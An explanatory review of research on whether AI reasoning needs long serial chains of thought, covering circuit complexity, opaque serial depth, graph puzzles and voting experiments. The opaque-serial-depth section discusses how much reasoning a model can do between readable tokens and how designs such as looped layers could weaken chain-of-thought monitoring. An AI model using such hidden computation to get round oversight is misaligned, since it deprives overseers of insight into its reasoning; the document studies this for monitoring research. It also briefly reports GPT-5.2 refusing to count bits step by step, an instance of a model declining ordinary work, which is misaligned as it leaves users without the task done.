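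Running many steps in sequence doesn't guarantee deep computation either. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it over many steps until an image or a text is left. Liu and colleagues proved that if each step is a TC0 computation and the size of the answer stays fixed, a well-trained diffusion model can reliably solve only problems in TC0, even with infinitely many steps. They cite a diffusion language model that did about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024. Their theorem doesn't apply to chains of thought, but it is a good reason not to treat the number of sequential steps as a measure of the depth a model actually uses.

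### What remains unproved after 2026

The theorems about transformers are proved, but nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than P, or even smaller than NC1. If TC0 equaled P, fixed-depth circuits could solve everything that a polynomially long chain of thought can, and the chain would have no theoretical advantage. Inherently serial problems exist only if NC is smaller than P, which is also unproved. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their division between serial and parallel problems depends on this assumption.

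Almost all complexity theorists believe these classes are different, but progress towards a proof has been slow. Known limits on what fixed-depth circuits with majority gates (TC0) can do are very weak. In the 1990s, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that the usual techniques for proving such limits are unlikely to work against TC0, assuming standard cryptography is secure.

Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved in 2024, without relying on any unproved assumption, that a transformer with L layers can't apply L functions one after another to a long input unless its width grows like a power of the input length. Their result covers only transformers that answer in one pass, and doesn't rule out other parallel methods.

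AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but none of the best-known results separates TC0, NC and P. *Open No More* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026), an October blog post by two complexity theorists, described an OpenAI release of 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. One manuscript proves that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory. This shows that certain classes are equal, and all the problems in them were already known to be in NC. Another manuscript gives a method for multiplying n × n matrices in about n²·²⁵ operations, which reduces the total work on a task that could already be done in few parallel steps.

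November's most important result is more relevant here, but it also concerns total work. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, explain it by comparing the determinant with the permanent, which has the same formula but with every minus sign changed to a plus. Mathematicians have long known how to compute the determinant with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of an n × n matrix needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) of these operations, for some positive constant c, which eventually exceeds any polynomial. This is a lower bound on the size of the circuit, so it holds however many of the operations run in parallel.

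P versus NP, the question of whether finding a solution can be much harder than checking one, is still open. Fortnow and Gasarch wrote on 3 December, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), that they don't expect AI to settle it soon.

Another announcement from 2026 is a reason for some caution about such conjectures. Around 25 years ago, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which says that solving some problems takes nearly as much work as trying every possible answer. Hundreds of studies rely on it. According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic each said that one of their AI models had disproved it. Impagliazzo and Paturi are helping to organise an independent review. The theorist Ryan Williams had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years. The belief that NC is smaller than P has different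 grounds and may well be right, but it remains unproven, so the problems called "inherently serial" are known to be serial only if this widely held conjecture is true.

### Is answering mathematical questions inherently serial?

Liu and colleagues extend the theory from circuits to practical tasks with their Serial Scaling Hypothesis, a bold version of the necessity claim. They propose that four kinds of task are inherently serial: predicting cellular automata such as Rule 110, predicting the motion of many interacting bodies, making sequences of decisions and answering mathematical questions. They can support the claim for cellular automata and moving bodies with known results about simulating computers, but they rely on an analogy for mathematical questions.

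Liu and colleagues start from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. One can draw the solution to such a problem as a graph in which each quantity depends on earlier ones. If a shop sells three boxes of 12 pens and then takes back five pens, the final number sold depends on the number in the boxes. Solving the problem means going through the graph in order and doing the arithmetic. This resembles evaluating a circuit of additions and multiplications, which is P-complete in general. They conclude that mathematical question answering is likely inherently serial, and that competition problems, where finding an approach is also hard, likely are too.

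If every school problem can be written as a circuit, then school problems are no harder than circuits. To show that they are as hard, one has to write any given circuit as a school problem. Someone could presumably do this with a story of a million sentences, and the set of all such stories would then be P-complete. But the problems in GSM8K take only two to eight steps, so their difficulty for a language model can't come from the growth of depth with length.

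#### Calculations that only look sequential

Many longer calculations also have shortcuts. Suppose a bank adds 1% interest to an account every month and the owner then deposits £50. The balance after 1,024 months can be worked out in ten rounds instead of 1,024 steps, even though each balance depends on the last. The rule for each month is "multiply by 1.01 and add 50", and the rule for two months together has the same form, "multiply by 1.0201 and add 100.50". Combining neighbouring rules in pairs halves the number of rules each round, so ten rounds reduce 1,024 rules to one. This works just as well if the interest rate and the deposit change every month.

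The trick is a special case of more general results. An arithmetic formula is a calculation in which each intermediate result feeds into only one later step. Richard Brent proved in 1974 that every such formula has an equivalent whose depth is proportional to the logarithm of the original formula's length. Calculations that reuse intermediate results are harder to make shallow, but in 1983 Leslie Valiant and colleagues proved that circuits of additions and multiplications also have shallow equivalents of polynomial size when their degree is low. The degree is the largest number of variables that the circuit multiplies together. The depth of the shallow equivalent is roughly the logarithm of the original circuit's size times the logarithm of its degree.

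The "VP" in VP ≠ VNP is the class of low-degree polynomials that have polynomial-size circuits, so every polynomial in it also has a shallow circuit. The P-complete cases need a very high degree, which comes from repeatedly multiplying intermediate results together. Squaring a variable 30 times gives a degree of more than a billion. Solving word problems mostly means adding quantities or multiplying them by a price or number of days, so the degree stays low.

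Checking whether two points in a network are connected doesn't require following links one at a time. A parallel method first records which pairs of points are at most one link apart, then combines those records to find pairs at most two links apart, then four, then eight. Because the distance doubles each round, it can detect a path of a million links in 20 rounds. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can solve this problem without a written chain of thought if its number of layers grows in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the input. The model can get those layers by repeating the same block.

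But the parallel method does far more work than a sequential search. In a network of 1,000 points, each round of the simple version considers a billion combinations of a start, a midpoint and an end, while a sequential search looks at each link only once or twice. This example fits the claim that a sequential method can take much less computation without being the only method that works.

#### Finding a proof and checking it

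Competition and research mathematics require searching for the right approach as well as carrying out calculations. Fortnow and Gasarch illustrate this kind of search with the task of finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try.

This search is hard because the number of groups makes the total work large, not because it needs much depth. A group of 300 people contains 44,850 pairs, and a computer with enough processors could check all of those friendships at once. It could also check every group at the same time, because no group's check depends on the result of another.

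Proofs have the same structure. In a formal proof, each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. The earlier lines are already on the page, so a checker can examine all the lines at once. With 10,000 processors, checking a 10,000-line proof takes hardly longer than checking its slowest line. The search for a proof can also be divided, with different processors trying different candidates. Liu and colleagues concede that for problems believed to lie beyond P, the exponential amount of computation matters more than serial depth, so their hypothesis applies best to problems of moderate difficulty. Many of the mathematical questions people most want answered may be harder than that.

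Sequential work can still be useful in a search. Blind guessing is hopeless for long proofs, and a mathematician who has seen one approach fail has a better idea of what to try next. A long sequential search may therefore need far fewer attempts than a wide parallel one. No theorem shows how much of that saving requires sequential work and how much could come from a better first guess instead.

Liu and colleagues mention that one can avoid running a long computation in order by guessing the whole record of it and checking all the steps in parallel. Suppose a model guesses each of 100 intermediate results correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. The whole record will be right about once in 38,000 tries, which takes a lot of computation but is feasible. With 1,000 intermediate results, the chance is below 1 in 10⁴⁵. So whether parallel guessing can replace step-by-step computation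 depends heavily on how accurate the guesses are, and training improves their accuracy.

#### Typical cases and approximate answers

Complexity classes describe the hardest inputs of each length, so Liu and colleagues concede that their argument may not apply to typical cases or approximate answers. A coarser question can be much easier than the full one. In their example, testing whether a number is prime is in P, but no efficient method is known for finding its factors on ordinary computers.

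Approximation doesn't always help, though. Liu and colleagues constructed decision problems in which even choosing approximately optimal actions is inherently serial, again assuming that NC is smaller than P. A good choice in these problems depends on the outcome of a long computation, so a rough estimate of that outcome isn't enough. This is a stronger argument than the one about school arithmetic, but the problems were built for the proof, and how many real decisions are like them is an empirical question.

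The paper also cites experiments in which longer chains beat majority voting with the same number of tokens. Those results concern particular models and ways of combining answers, so they can't establish that a problem is outside NC. The paper's limitations section calls for tests of real tasks under different mixtures of serial and parallel computation.

### Opaque serial depth

TC0 and P are defined for inputs that grow without limit, but a real model has a fixed number of layers and a maximum text length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to quantify how much reasoning such a model can do between one readable token and the next. People often monitor AI systems by reading their chains of thought, and this works less well if a lot of reasoning can happen between tokens.

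Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something readable. For an ordinary transformer, this is the depth of one forward pass. Formally, it is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. That circuit is usually too hard to find, so researchers calculate the depth of a circuit they can write down, which gives an upper bound.

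Each operation in the circuit may combine at most two numbers, so adding up 1,024 numbers counts as ten steps. A tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output shows how the counting works:

- The units in the first hidden layer multiply the input by a weight and apply a simple function to the result, which takes 2 steps.
- Those in the second hidden layer multiply, add four numbers in two rounds and apply the function, which takes 4 steps.
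- The output unit multiplies and adds four numbers, which takes 3 steps.

The total is 9, although the network performs many more operations than that side by side.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bound is 4,490 steps for the version with 1 billion parameters, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. Making the model 27 times larger raises the bound only about 2.6 times. The length of the text matters even less. For the largest model, the bound is 11,322 plus 20 times the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds 20 steps. By contrast, a chain of 10,000 tokens raises the bound on total depth to more than 100 million steps.

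The bound limits how many sequential steps a forward pass can do, but the number of useful steps may be far smaller. Most of the counted steps are additions in sums over long lists of numbers, and not every addition completes a step of an argument. The bound also doesn't show how much depth a given mathematical problem needs. It limits what a model can do without writing out intermediate steps, so it could show that a chain of thought is necessary only when combined with a lower bound on the sequential steps the problem requires.

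What counts as readable is also a matter of judgement. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific but fairly permissive rule that can be applied before training begins. A token counts as readable if the model first learned to use it by imitating human text, code or other understandable material, and if the developers have neither added new kinds of output nor turned the tokens into a code for something else. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change the measure, even if it garbles the chain of thought. Sheffield and colleagues accept this flaw because legibility is hard to define, while depth is easy to calculate from a model's design.

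Their version also fixes the type of operation and limits the circuit to 10²⁶ operations. The limit can be this loose because theorists doubt that moderate extra width can generally reduce depth by much. For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly the number of layers times a per-layer factor of 17 + 4 log₂(layer width) + log₂(text length in tokens), with both logarithms rounded up. For a model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the factor is 17 + 52 + 17 = 86, so the depth is about 8,600.

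Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight chain-of-thought model with a depth above 17,000 by this measure, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Depth has grown slowly in recent years, with a few exceptions such as Kimi-K3. Developers have mostly added serial computation by letting models write more.

Some newer designs could change this. Running the same layers k times before each token multiplies the depth by k. If a model passes its internal state back to its first layer rather than writing a token, each step adds the depth of another forward pass. A thousand steps would raise the 100-layer model's depth from 8,600 to 8.6 million without producing a readable word. Sheffield and colleagues mention some reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may repeat layers, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said the depth of its computation is within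 a factor of two of GPT-4's.

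## Puzzles whose required number of steps is known

Nobody knows how many steps a competition problem needs, so we can't tell whether a model that spent 20,000 tokens on one needed them all. Artificial puzzles avoid this problem because the experimenter decides how many steps depend on one another. The experimenter can then give some runs enough tokens for all the steps and others fewer, and check whether any number of short runs can match one long run.

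A puzzle with a long solution doesn't always need a long sequential computation. *LEAD* (2026) uses two classic puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves n disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of n pieces swap places, takes (n + 1)² − 1. For ten disks, the answer is a list of 1,023 moves, so any solver has to write that much. But a solver can work out each move separately, because the disk that moves at step k depends only on how many times 2 divides k. With enough processors, it could compute all the moves at once. A better test would have a short answer that takes many steps in sequence to find.

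### Two paths and a coin toss

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, built such a puzzle from graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) joined by links (edges). The simplest version has two separate paths of equal length. With five vertices each, it could look like this:

```
7 — 2 — 9 — 4 — 1
3 — 8 — 6 — 0 — 5
```

The model gets a list of links instead of the drawing, in random order and with random labels: 9–4, 3–8, 0–6, 2–7, 5–0, 1–4, 8–6, 9–2. It must determine whether 7 is on the same path as 1 or as 5. Starting from 7, the links lead to 2, then 9, then 4, then 1, so four lookups show that 7 is on the same path as 1.

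Mirtaheri and colleagues treat a chain of thought as a series of these lookups, each revealing the neighbours of one vertex. If each path has L vertices, L − 1 lookups are always enough. They proved that with (L − 2)/2 lookups or fewer, the chance of a right answer is exactly one half.

For the proof, suppose each path has ten vertices, with nine gaps between neighbouring positions. At each gap the two paths either run straight on or cross, and every crossing changes which end the start leads to. One lookup reveals the links on both sides of a vertex, so it settles at most two gaps, and four lookups settle at most eight. At the remaining gap, straight and crossed are still equally likely, so what the run has learned about the other eight doesn't help it identify the correct end. A majority vote works by amplifying a tendency towards the right answer, and on average these runs have no such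 tendency.

However, this argument doesn't depend on the order of the lookups, so a run that made all four at once would be just as limited. The theorem is about how much of the graph a single run has to read, and only indirectly about how many steps it has to take in sequence.

### Bridge graphs, where short runs can get lucky

The two-path theorem allows short runs fewer lookups than there are links between the start and the end, which could be considered unfair. Mirtaheri and colleagues therefore designed a second puzzle, the bridge graph, in which even a run with more lookups than the shortest route needs will usually fail.

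A bridge graph is a row of intersections. Two routes lead from each intersection to the next, one short and one long, and nothing at the fork shows which is which. Some versions add dead ends. The puzzle contains two copies of the graph, and the model must identify which copy's far end is connected to the start. A run may look up only vertices it has already reached.

If the long route at each intersection is twice the length of the short one, a run takes the short route about half the time, so on average it needs at least 1.5 times the length of the shortest path. It can finish in much less only by happening to take the short route at well over half of the intersections, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially as the number of intersections grows.

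With 400 intersections and routes of length 5 and 10, the shortest path is 2,000 links long. By the theorem, a suitable search with 4,800 lookups succeeds at least 99.97% of the time. With 2,400 lookups, any search reaches the end at most about six times in a million. Majority voting over these half-length runs would need more than a billion runs to be right two-thirds of the time. Even with a checker that could pick out the runs that found a complete path, it would still take tens of thousands.

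These results are about lookups, and applying them to transformers is a guess. The guess is based on earlier work suggesting that a transformer with few layers can look only a few links ahead, and Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that it has no direct theoretical backing. They did prove a cruder result about transformers themselves. If a widely believed conjecture about fixed-depth circuits holds, even a vote among a polynomial number of chains can't reliably solve connectivity when the length of each chain stays fixed as the graph grows. The vote adds only one majority gate, so the chains and the vote together still form a fixed-depth circuit.

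### Small models trained on the puzzle

Mirtaheri and colleagues then trained four-layer transformers from scratch on bridge graphs with up to five levels. Some models learned from examples that listed only the shortest path, some from a path that might include detours, and some from the full record of a search, including wrong turns. Every model saw the same number of training tokens. An answer counted only if the chain was a valid exploration from the start to one of the two possible ends.

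On the largest graphs, the models trained on full searches were right every time. Those trained on paths with detours were right 11.16% of the time, and those trained on shortest paths were right 0.0% of the time.

The measured accuracy of the shortest-path models matched that of choosing at random at each intersection. These models had seen vast numbers of shortest paths but still could not tell a short route from a long one before following it. There are three ways to go at the first intersection and four at each later one (short route, long route, dead end, and the unused route back), so random choices follow the shortest path through d levels with probability 1/(3 × 4^(d−1)). For five levels, that is 1 in 768. Reaching 95% accuracy would then take nearly 1,800 chains, even with a perfect checker and a coin toss when every chain fails, and each extra level would multiply that number by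 four.

When Mirtaheri and colleagues gave the search-trained model a fixed total number of tokens, generating one longer chain always worked better than sampling several shorter ones.

Two further experiments are harder to reconcile with the necessity claim. In one, the researchers took a model trained on paths with detours, let it attempt new three-level puzzles, and retrained it on its own successful chains. After four rounds its accuracy had risen from 21% to 92%, and its chains had become longer, much as DeepSeek's did during reinforcement learning. The likely reason is that a four-layer network can't compute which branch is better, but it can explore them. In the other experiment, two-layer models failed on the larger graphs when they listed each vertex once, but succeeded when they also wrote out every backtracking step. So the chain length that works depends on the network as well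 as the puzzle, and a deeper network might succeed with a shorter chain.

### The threshold in larger models

The same pattern appeared in three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave them 32 relabelled versions of a small bridge graph. They made each model write 4,096 tokens, putting "wait" in place of any attempt to stop. They then cut the chains of thought off at different points and forced an answer. For the votes, they used up to 64 chains per graph.

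Accuracy stayed close to chance (50%) until the chains were roughly 1,000 tokens long. Adding votes hardly helped until the chains reached that length, and once they were long enough, extra votes became a better use of tokens than extra length. This threshold is the main thing the puzzles add to the published score curves, which rise smoothly because they average over problems of varying difficulty.

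However, a thousand tokens seems high for this puzzle. In the paper's sample question, the graph has 34 vertices, and the start and the correct end are four links apart. The models used many of their tokens to describe their planned approach, and a chain cut off at 500 tokens may hardly have begun to search. The threshold therefore includes a lot of planning text. A terser model would presumably need far fewer tokens, but the experiment can't show how few.

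### Voting instead of steps, and voting on each step

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used an even simpler task that requires no ideas from the model. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. It then gets some of the words and has to keep a running total of their numbers. The number of words sets the number of steps.

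Even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers at a time without a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet added 432, Grok 4 added 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro added 120, each with at least 80% accuracy.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether parallel runs could replace a chain of thought, giving Gemma 3 12B two words per turn. In one condition, the model wrote a chain of thought. In the other, it answered directly many times, until the answers had used as many tokens as the chain, and the researchers took the most frequent answer. Voting did slightly better than a single direct answer but far worse than the chain of thought. The researchers note that voting does much better on mathematics and common-sense questions.

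This is weaker evidence for depth than it looks. As Sinha and colleagues point out, a fixed-depth circuit can add up a list of numbers, so a transformer could in principle learn to do it in one pass. They added a harder version in which the model multiplies 2 × 2 tables of numbers (matrices), a task that probably does need more depth as the list grows. The models without a chain of thought failed to multiply even two matrices. But multiplying two takes only eight multiplications, which can all happen at once, followed by four additions. A model with dozens of layers has enough depth for that, so the models failed because their training had never taught them to do the calculation without writing out the steps.

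Small error rates also add up over long puzzles. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't correct itself, has a 50% chance of getting through 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of getting through 693. Sinha and colleagues also found that models without a chain of thought became less accurate after seeing their own earlier mistakes. Accuracy may therefore collapse at some length for reasons unrelated to the puzzle's depth.

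Voting can be very effective against that kind of failure. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports that gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the new position. The system repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other, then went on to the next move. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these were often wrong.

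If a single answer is right with probability p and always competes with the same wrong one, the right answer is the first to lead by k votes with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k). With an error rate of one in a thousand and k = 3, the vote fails about once in a billion steps, so a run of a million steps has roughly a 99.9% chance of containing no errors, compared with practically no chance without voting. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which wasn't quite true (one step took 18 rounds), but the system still finished without a mistake.

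Voting failed with Gemma because it was meant to replace the written steps. It succeeded with gpt-4.1-mini in the Tower of Hanoi because the system kept every step and used votes only to make each one more reliable. The votes could run in parallel, but the system still needed more than a million rounds, one after another.

### Problems that need many tokens but little depth

For a third group of puzzles, there are proofs of how many reasoning tokens they need. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a transformer can move only a little information through the text each time it produces a token. It uses a simplified model called a bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO. Wherever the text is split in two, the model can carry only a fixed number of bits summarizing the earlier part and a fixed number of individual tokens from it, selected based on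 the later part. Each new reasoning token allows another look at the earlier text.

They studied four problems under this limit:

| Problem | Question | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MAJORITY | Does a list of n bits have more ones than zeros? | At least proportional to n |
| MATCH3 | Do two numbers in a list of n add up with the last one to zero, in clock-style arithmetic? | Proportional to n |
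| REACHABILITY | Can one get from one vertex to another along m one-way links? | At least proportional to m |
| Pointer chasing | Where does one end up after following k pointers through a list of n? | k are enough, however long the list |

The argument for the MAJORITY result is roughly that the summary has a fixed size, so it can't hold an exact count for a long list, and each reasoning token can inspect only a few of the bits directly. If the chain is too short, an adversary can build two lists that give the model the same information at every step, even though only one of them has a majority of ones. The model must then give the same answer to both, so it gets one of them wrong.

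Tomlinson and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.2 with inputs of 5 to 101 items and 500 questions at each size. With reasoning on, the model was almost always right, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly linearly with input size. With reasoning off, its accuracy soon fell to chance as inputs grew. On easy comparison tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list, it did well without reasoning, and with reasoning on it used barely more tokens for longer lists. Gemini 2.5 Pro used more tokens, 8,000 to 9,000 on MAJORITY and MATCH3 with 101 items, but got only about three quarters of the larger MAJORITY questions right.

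Length limits hurt, but less than those token counts suggest. With its hidden reasoning off, GPT-5.2 received instructions to solve the problem in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. For MATCH3 and REACHABILITY, 50 and 100 words closed only part of the gap at the largest size, while 200 words were enough for nearly perfect accuracy. Much of the model's usual reasoning on these problems was therefore unnecessary. (MAJORITY gave no clean result, since GPT-5.2 often refused to count the bits one by one or jumped to a wrong total.)

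MAJORITY appears in the table, but it does not need long step-by-step computation. A single majority gate solves it by definition, and even without one, adding in pairs gives the total of 101 bits in seven rounds. MAJORITY needs many tokens in the BAPO model because each token carries so little information, although the counting itself can be done in parallel.

Pointer chasing is nearly the reverse. Following ten pointers through a list of a million takes only ten tokens, but in the obvious method each token depends on the one before. A chain of ten tokens can therefore involve more dependence between steps than a chain of a million, so a chain's length is a poor measure of the depth a problem requires, even when that length is provably necessary.

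The proofs also depend on which simplified model of a transformer they use. In the BAPO model, deciding whether a list contains an odd number of ones takes a single token, because a one-bit summary is enough. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) uses a model in which each attention head looks at exactly one position, and in that model the same problem needs a total number of tokens proportional to the length of the list.

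### What changes when the runs can communicate

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used the odd-or-even problem to compare voting with teamwork. Suppose a list of 1,024 bits is split among 32 agents, each a separate run of the model with 32 of the bits. Each agent works out whether its part has an odd number of ones. The agents then merge their results in pairs, which takes five rounds. The longest chain of dependent steps is about 32 + 5 = 37, compared with roughly 1,024 for a single agent, while the total work is about the same. With one agent per bit, this chain shortens to around ten steps.

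Independent voting does much worse than this. If every voter sees the whole list but may write only about log n tokens, the number of voters needed for a list of n bits grows exponentially in some power of n. In tests with Llama 3.3 70B, merging partial results beat majority voting by a margin that grew with list length, consistent with the theory.

Communication doesn't always reduce depth. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also studied questions such as "Who is the boss of the friend of George?", with the facts divided among the agents. If a different agent holds each fact, the agents have to find George's friend before they can look up the friend's boss. In the worst case, k such lookups take about k rounds, however many agents there are. Of these puzzles, this one comes closest to requiring step-by-step work even when agents coordinate in parallel, although the result assumes that agents hold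 separate facts and exchange one token at a time.

The connectivity puzzles involve finding connections in a graph, which can be done quickly in parallel, for example with the doubling method from complexity theory. On the two-path puzzle, coordinated runs could look up every vertex at once and then join the pieces in pairs. For paths of 1,024 vertices, this takes 2,048 lookups instead of about 1,000, but only about ten rounds of merging. Mirtaheri and colleagues found an exponential gap between one long chain and many independent chains. This is strong evidence against independent sampling on such puzzles, but it doesn't count against coordinated runs, which can share their results.

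We don't know how closely real questions resemble these puzzles. Because the labels are random, nothing a model learned in training can help it at a fork, whereas a mathematician choosing between two approaches usually has some idea which is more promising. As with guessed intermediate results, parallel attempts can work only if each choice is accurate enough. Over 20 forks, about one run in a million avoids every wrong turn if each choice is right half the time, compared with about one in eight if each is right 90% of the time.

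## One long chain against many short ones at equal cost

On real benchmarks, where the required number of steps is unknown, researchers can still fix the total number of tokens a model generates for each problem and vary how many chains they are divided into. For example, 24,000 tokens can be divided into one chain of 24,000, six of 4,000 or 48 of 500.

The results conflict badly. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) reports that sequential reasoning beat parallel reasoning in 43 of 45 comparisons, while *Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports that parallel reasoning was ahead by up to 22 points. Both papers held the token budget fixed, and much of the disagreement comes from how each treated the chains in the method that lost.

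### What many attempts can achieve

For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each independent attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, 64 independent attempts will include a right answer about 96% of the time. Picking out that answer requires a checker, such as a set of hidden tests or a program that verifies proofs.

A majority vote needs no checker, but it fails whenever some wrong answer is more common than the right one. Suppose the right answer comes up 5% of the time and the most common wrong answer 20%. Then 64 attempts will produce about three right answers and 13 copies of the wrong one, and the vote will be right less than 1% of the time. More votes would lower its accuracy further. If the figures are 40% and 30% instead, 64 votes raise accuracy from 40% to just over 80%.

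The formula applies to a single problem, so an average score can mislead. A model that scores 5% on a benchmark might solve every problem once in 20 tries, or it might always solve the same 5% of problems and never the rest, so that 64 attempts still score 5%. Researchers therefore estimate pass@k separately for each problem. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard method of drawing n answers, counting the c correct ones, and calculating the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain at least one correct answer. With one correct answer among 20, half of all groups of ten contain it.

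### Making one chain longer

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary open-weight model, on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. They then controlled the length of its chains with a blunt method they call budget forcing. To shorten a chain, they ended the reasoning at a set number of tokens and made the model answer. To lengthen it, they blocked the model's attempt to stop and inserted "Wait", the trick that Mirtaheri and colleagues used on graph puzzles.

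Forcing the model to continue when it would have stopped raised its score on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of 30. The gains had flattened out by the sixth forced continuation, and too many could send the model into repetitive loops.

*L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model to aim for a length given in the prompt. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and every answer lost 0.0003 for each token above or below the target, so a miss of 1,000 tokens lowered the reward by 0.3. At targets from 512 to 3,600 tokens, each doubling of length raised accuracy by roughly the same amount.

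Aggarwal and Welleck also applied budget forcing to the model they had started from. At 512 and 1,024 tokens it scored 20 to 25 points below L1, and its accuracy rose more steeply with length. They attribute this partly to abrupt cut-offs, which often stop the model in the middle of an argument. Measuring accuracy by cutting chains off therefore exaggerates how many tokens the problems need, because a model that is given its limit in advance can learn to make a shorter argument.

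Neither experiment separates the effect of depth from that of total work. Muennighoff and colleagues did add a parallel comparison, in which majority voting among up to 64 answers did not match s1. But the answers came from the original Qwen model, which lacked s1's extra training and scored only 26.7% with one attempt, so the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of sequential work. When the single chain stopped improving, the researchers sampled 16 chains from s1 in parallel for each problem.

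### Parallel chains with a limit of 4,096 tokens

Sharma and Chopra compared parallel and sequential reasoning within the same model, testing five open-weight models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. In the parallel condition, the model wrote three, six or nine separate chains of up to 4,096 tokens each, and a vote among their answers determined the final one. In the sequential condition, it took three, six or nine steps with the same token limit per step. At each step after the first, the model was prompted to review its earlier reasoning and continue, and the final answer came from a vote among the steps' answers. The gap was largest for Qwen3-235B on AIME 2025, where it scored 76.7% with six sequential steps and 30.0% with six parallel chains.

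One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so that gap is 14 problems out of 30, far too many to be luck. Many of the other wins are much smaller. Of the 30 comparisons on AIME, one was a tie, five were decided by one problem and three by two. The 45 comparisons also reuse the same models and questions, so the 43 wins are weaker evidence than they sound. Some of the paper's numbers also conflict. GPT-OSS-20B's score with six steps on AIME 2025 is given as 60.0% in one place, but elsewhere none of seven voting rules gets it above 50.0%.

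The bigger problem is the limit of 4,096 tokens. A sequential run that reached it mid-calculation could continue from where it had stopped, but a parallel chain ended there, and the next one started from the beginning. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 8,793 tokens on similar competition problems. If the models in this experiment needed close to that many, most of their parallel chains never reached an answer. Sharma and Chopra excluded invalid answers from the vote, so six chains may sometimes have produced only two or three votes.

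The results are consistent with parallel chains running out of tokens before they reach an answer. Nine parallel chains of Qwen3-235B scored 36.7% on AIME 2025 with a total budget of 36,864 tokens, while three sequential steps scored 50.0% with a third of that. With six chains or steps, the sequential advantage averaged 22 points on the AIME exams but only 4 points on GPQA Diamond, where the questions are multiple-choice and a model can probably reach an answer sooner. Another possible explanation for the difference is that mathematics needs more steps than science questions do. Comparing three parallel chains of 8,192 tokens with six of 4,096, which have the same total budget, would help to tell these explanations apart.

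The experiment is still good evidence that many short chains can't replace a long one when each is too short to finish, similar to the threshold in the graph puzzles. But it doesn't show that the problems need 24,576 tokens in sequence.

### Chains forced past their natural end

Ghosal and colleagues tested three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters trained on R1's output. On GSM8K, the smallest scored 82.2% with its natural chains, which averaged 385 tokens. Inserting "Wait" whenever it was about to stop raised the score to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens, but lowered it to 70.3% at 15,980. Using about 16,000 tokens for separate chains, enough for about 41 of natural length, and taking a vote raised the score by about 10 points.

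To explain the rise and fall, they sampled several final answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy, a standard measure of scatter, which rose from 0.23 to 2.79 on GSM8K. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the early gains are an illusion, because more scatter at first makes the right answer more likely to be sampled and later makes it less likely. They support this with a simple mathematical model in which both the answers and the rewards follow bell curves. The conclusion seems too strong, because the language model did answer more questions correctly at 1,100 tokens, and the mathematical model can't show whether it did so through luck or by correcting mistakes.

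This experiment nearly reverses the setup of the previous one, and in both, the method with badly chosen chain lengths did worse. Sharma and Chopra gave the sequential run room to finish but cut the parallel chains short, while Ghosal and colleagues let the parallel chains finish but pushed the sequential one far past the point where the model would have stopped.

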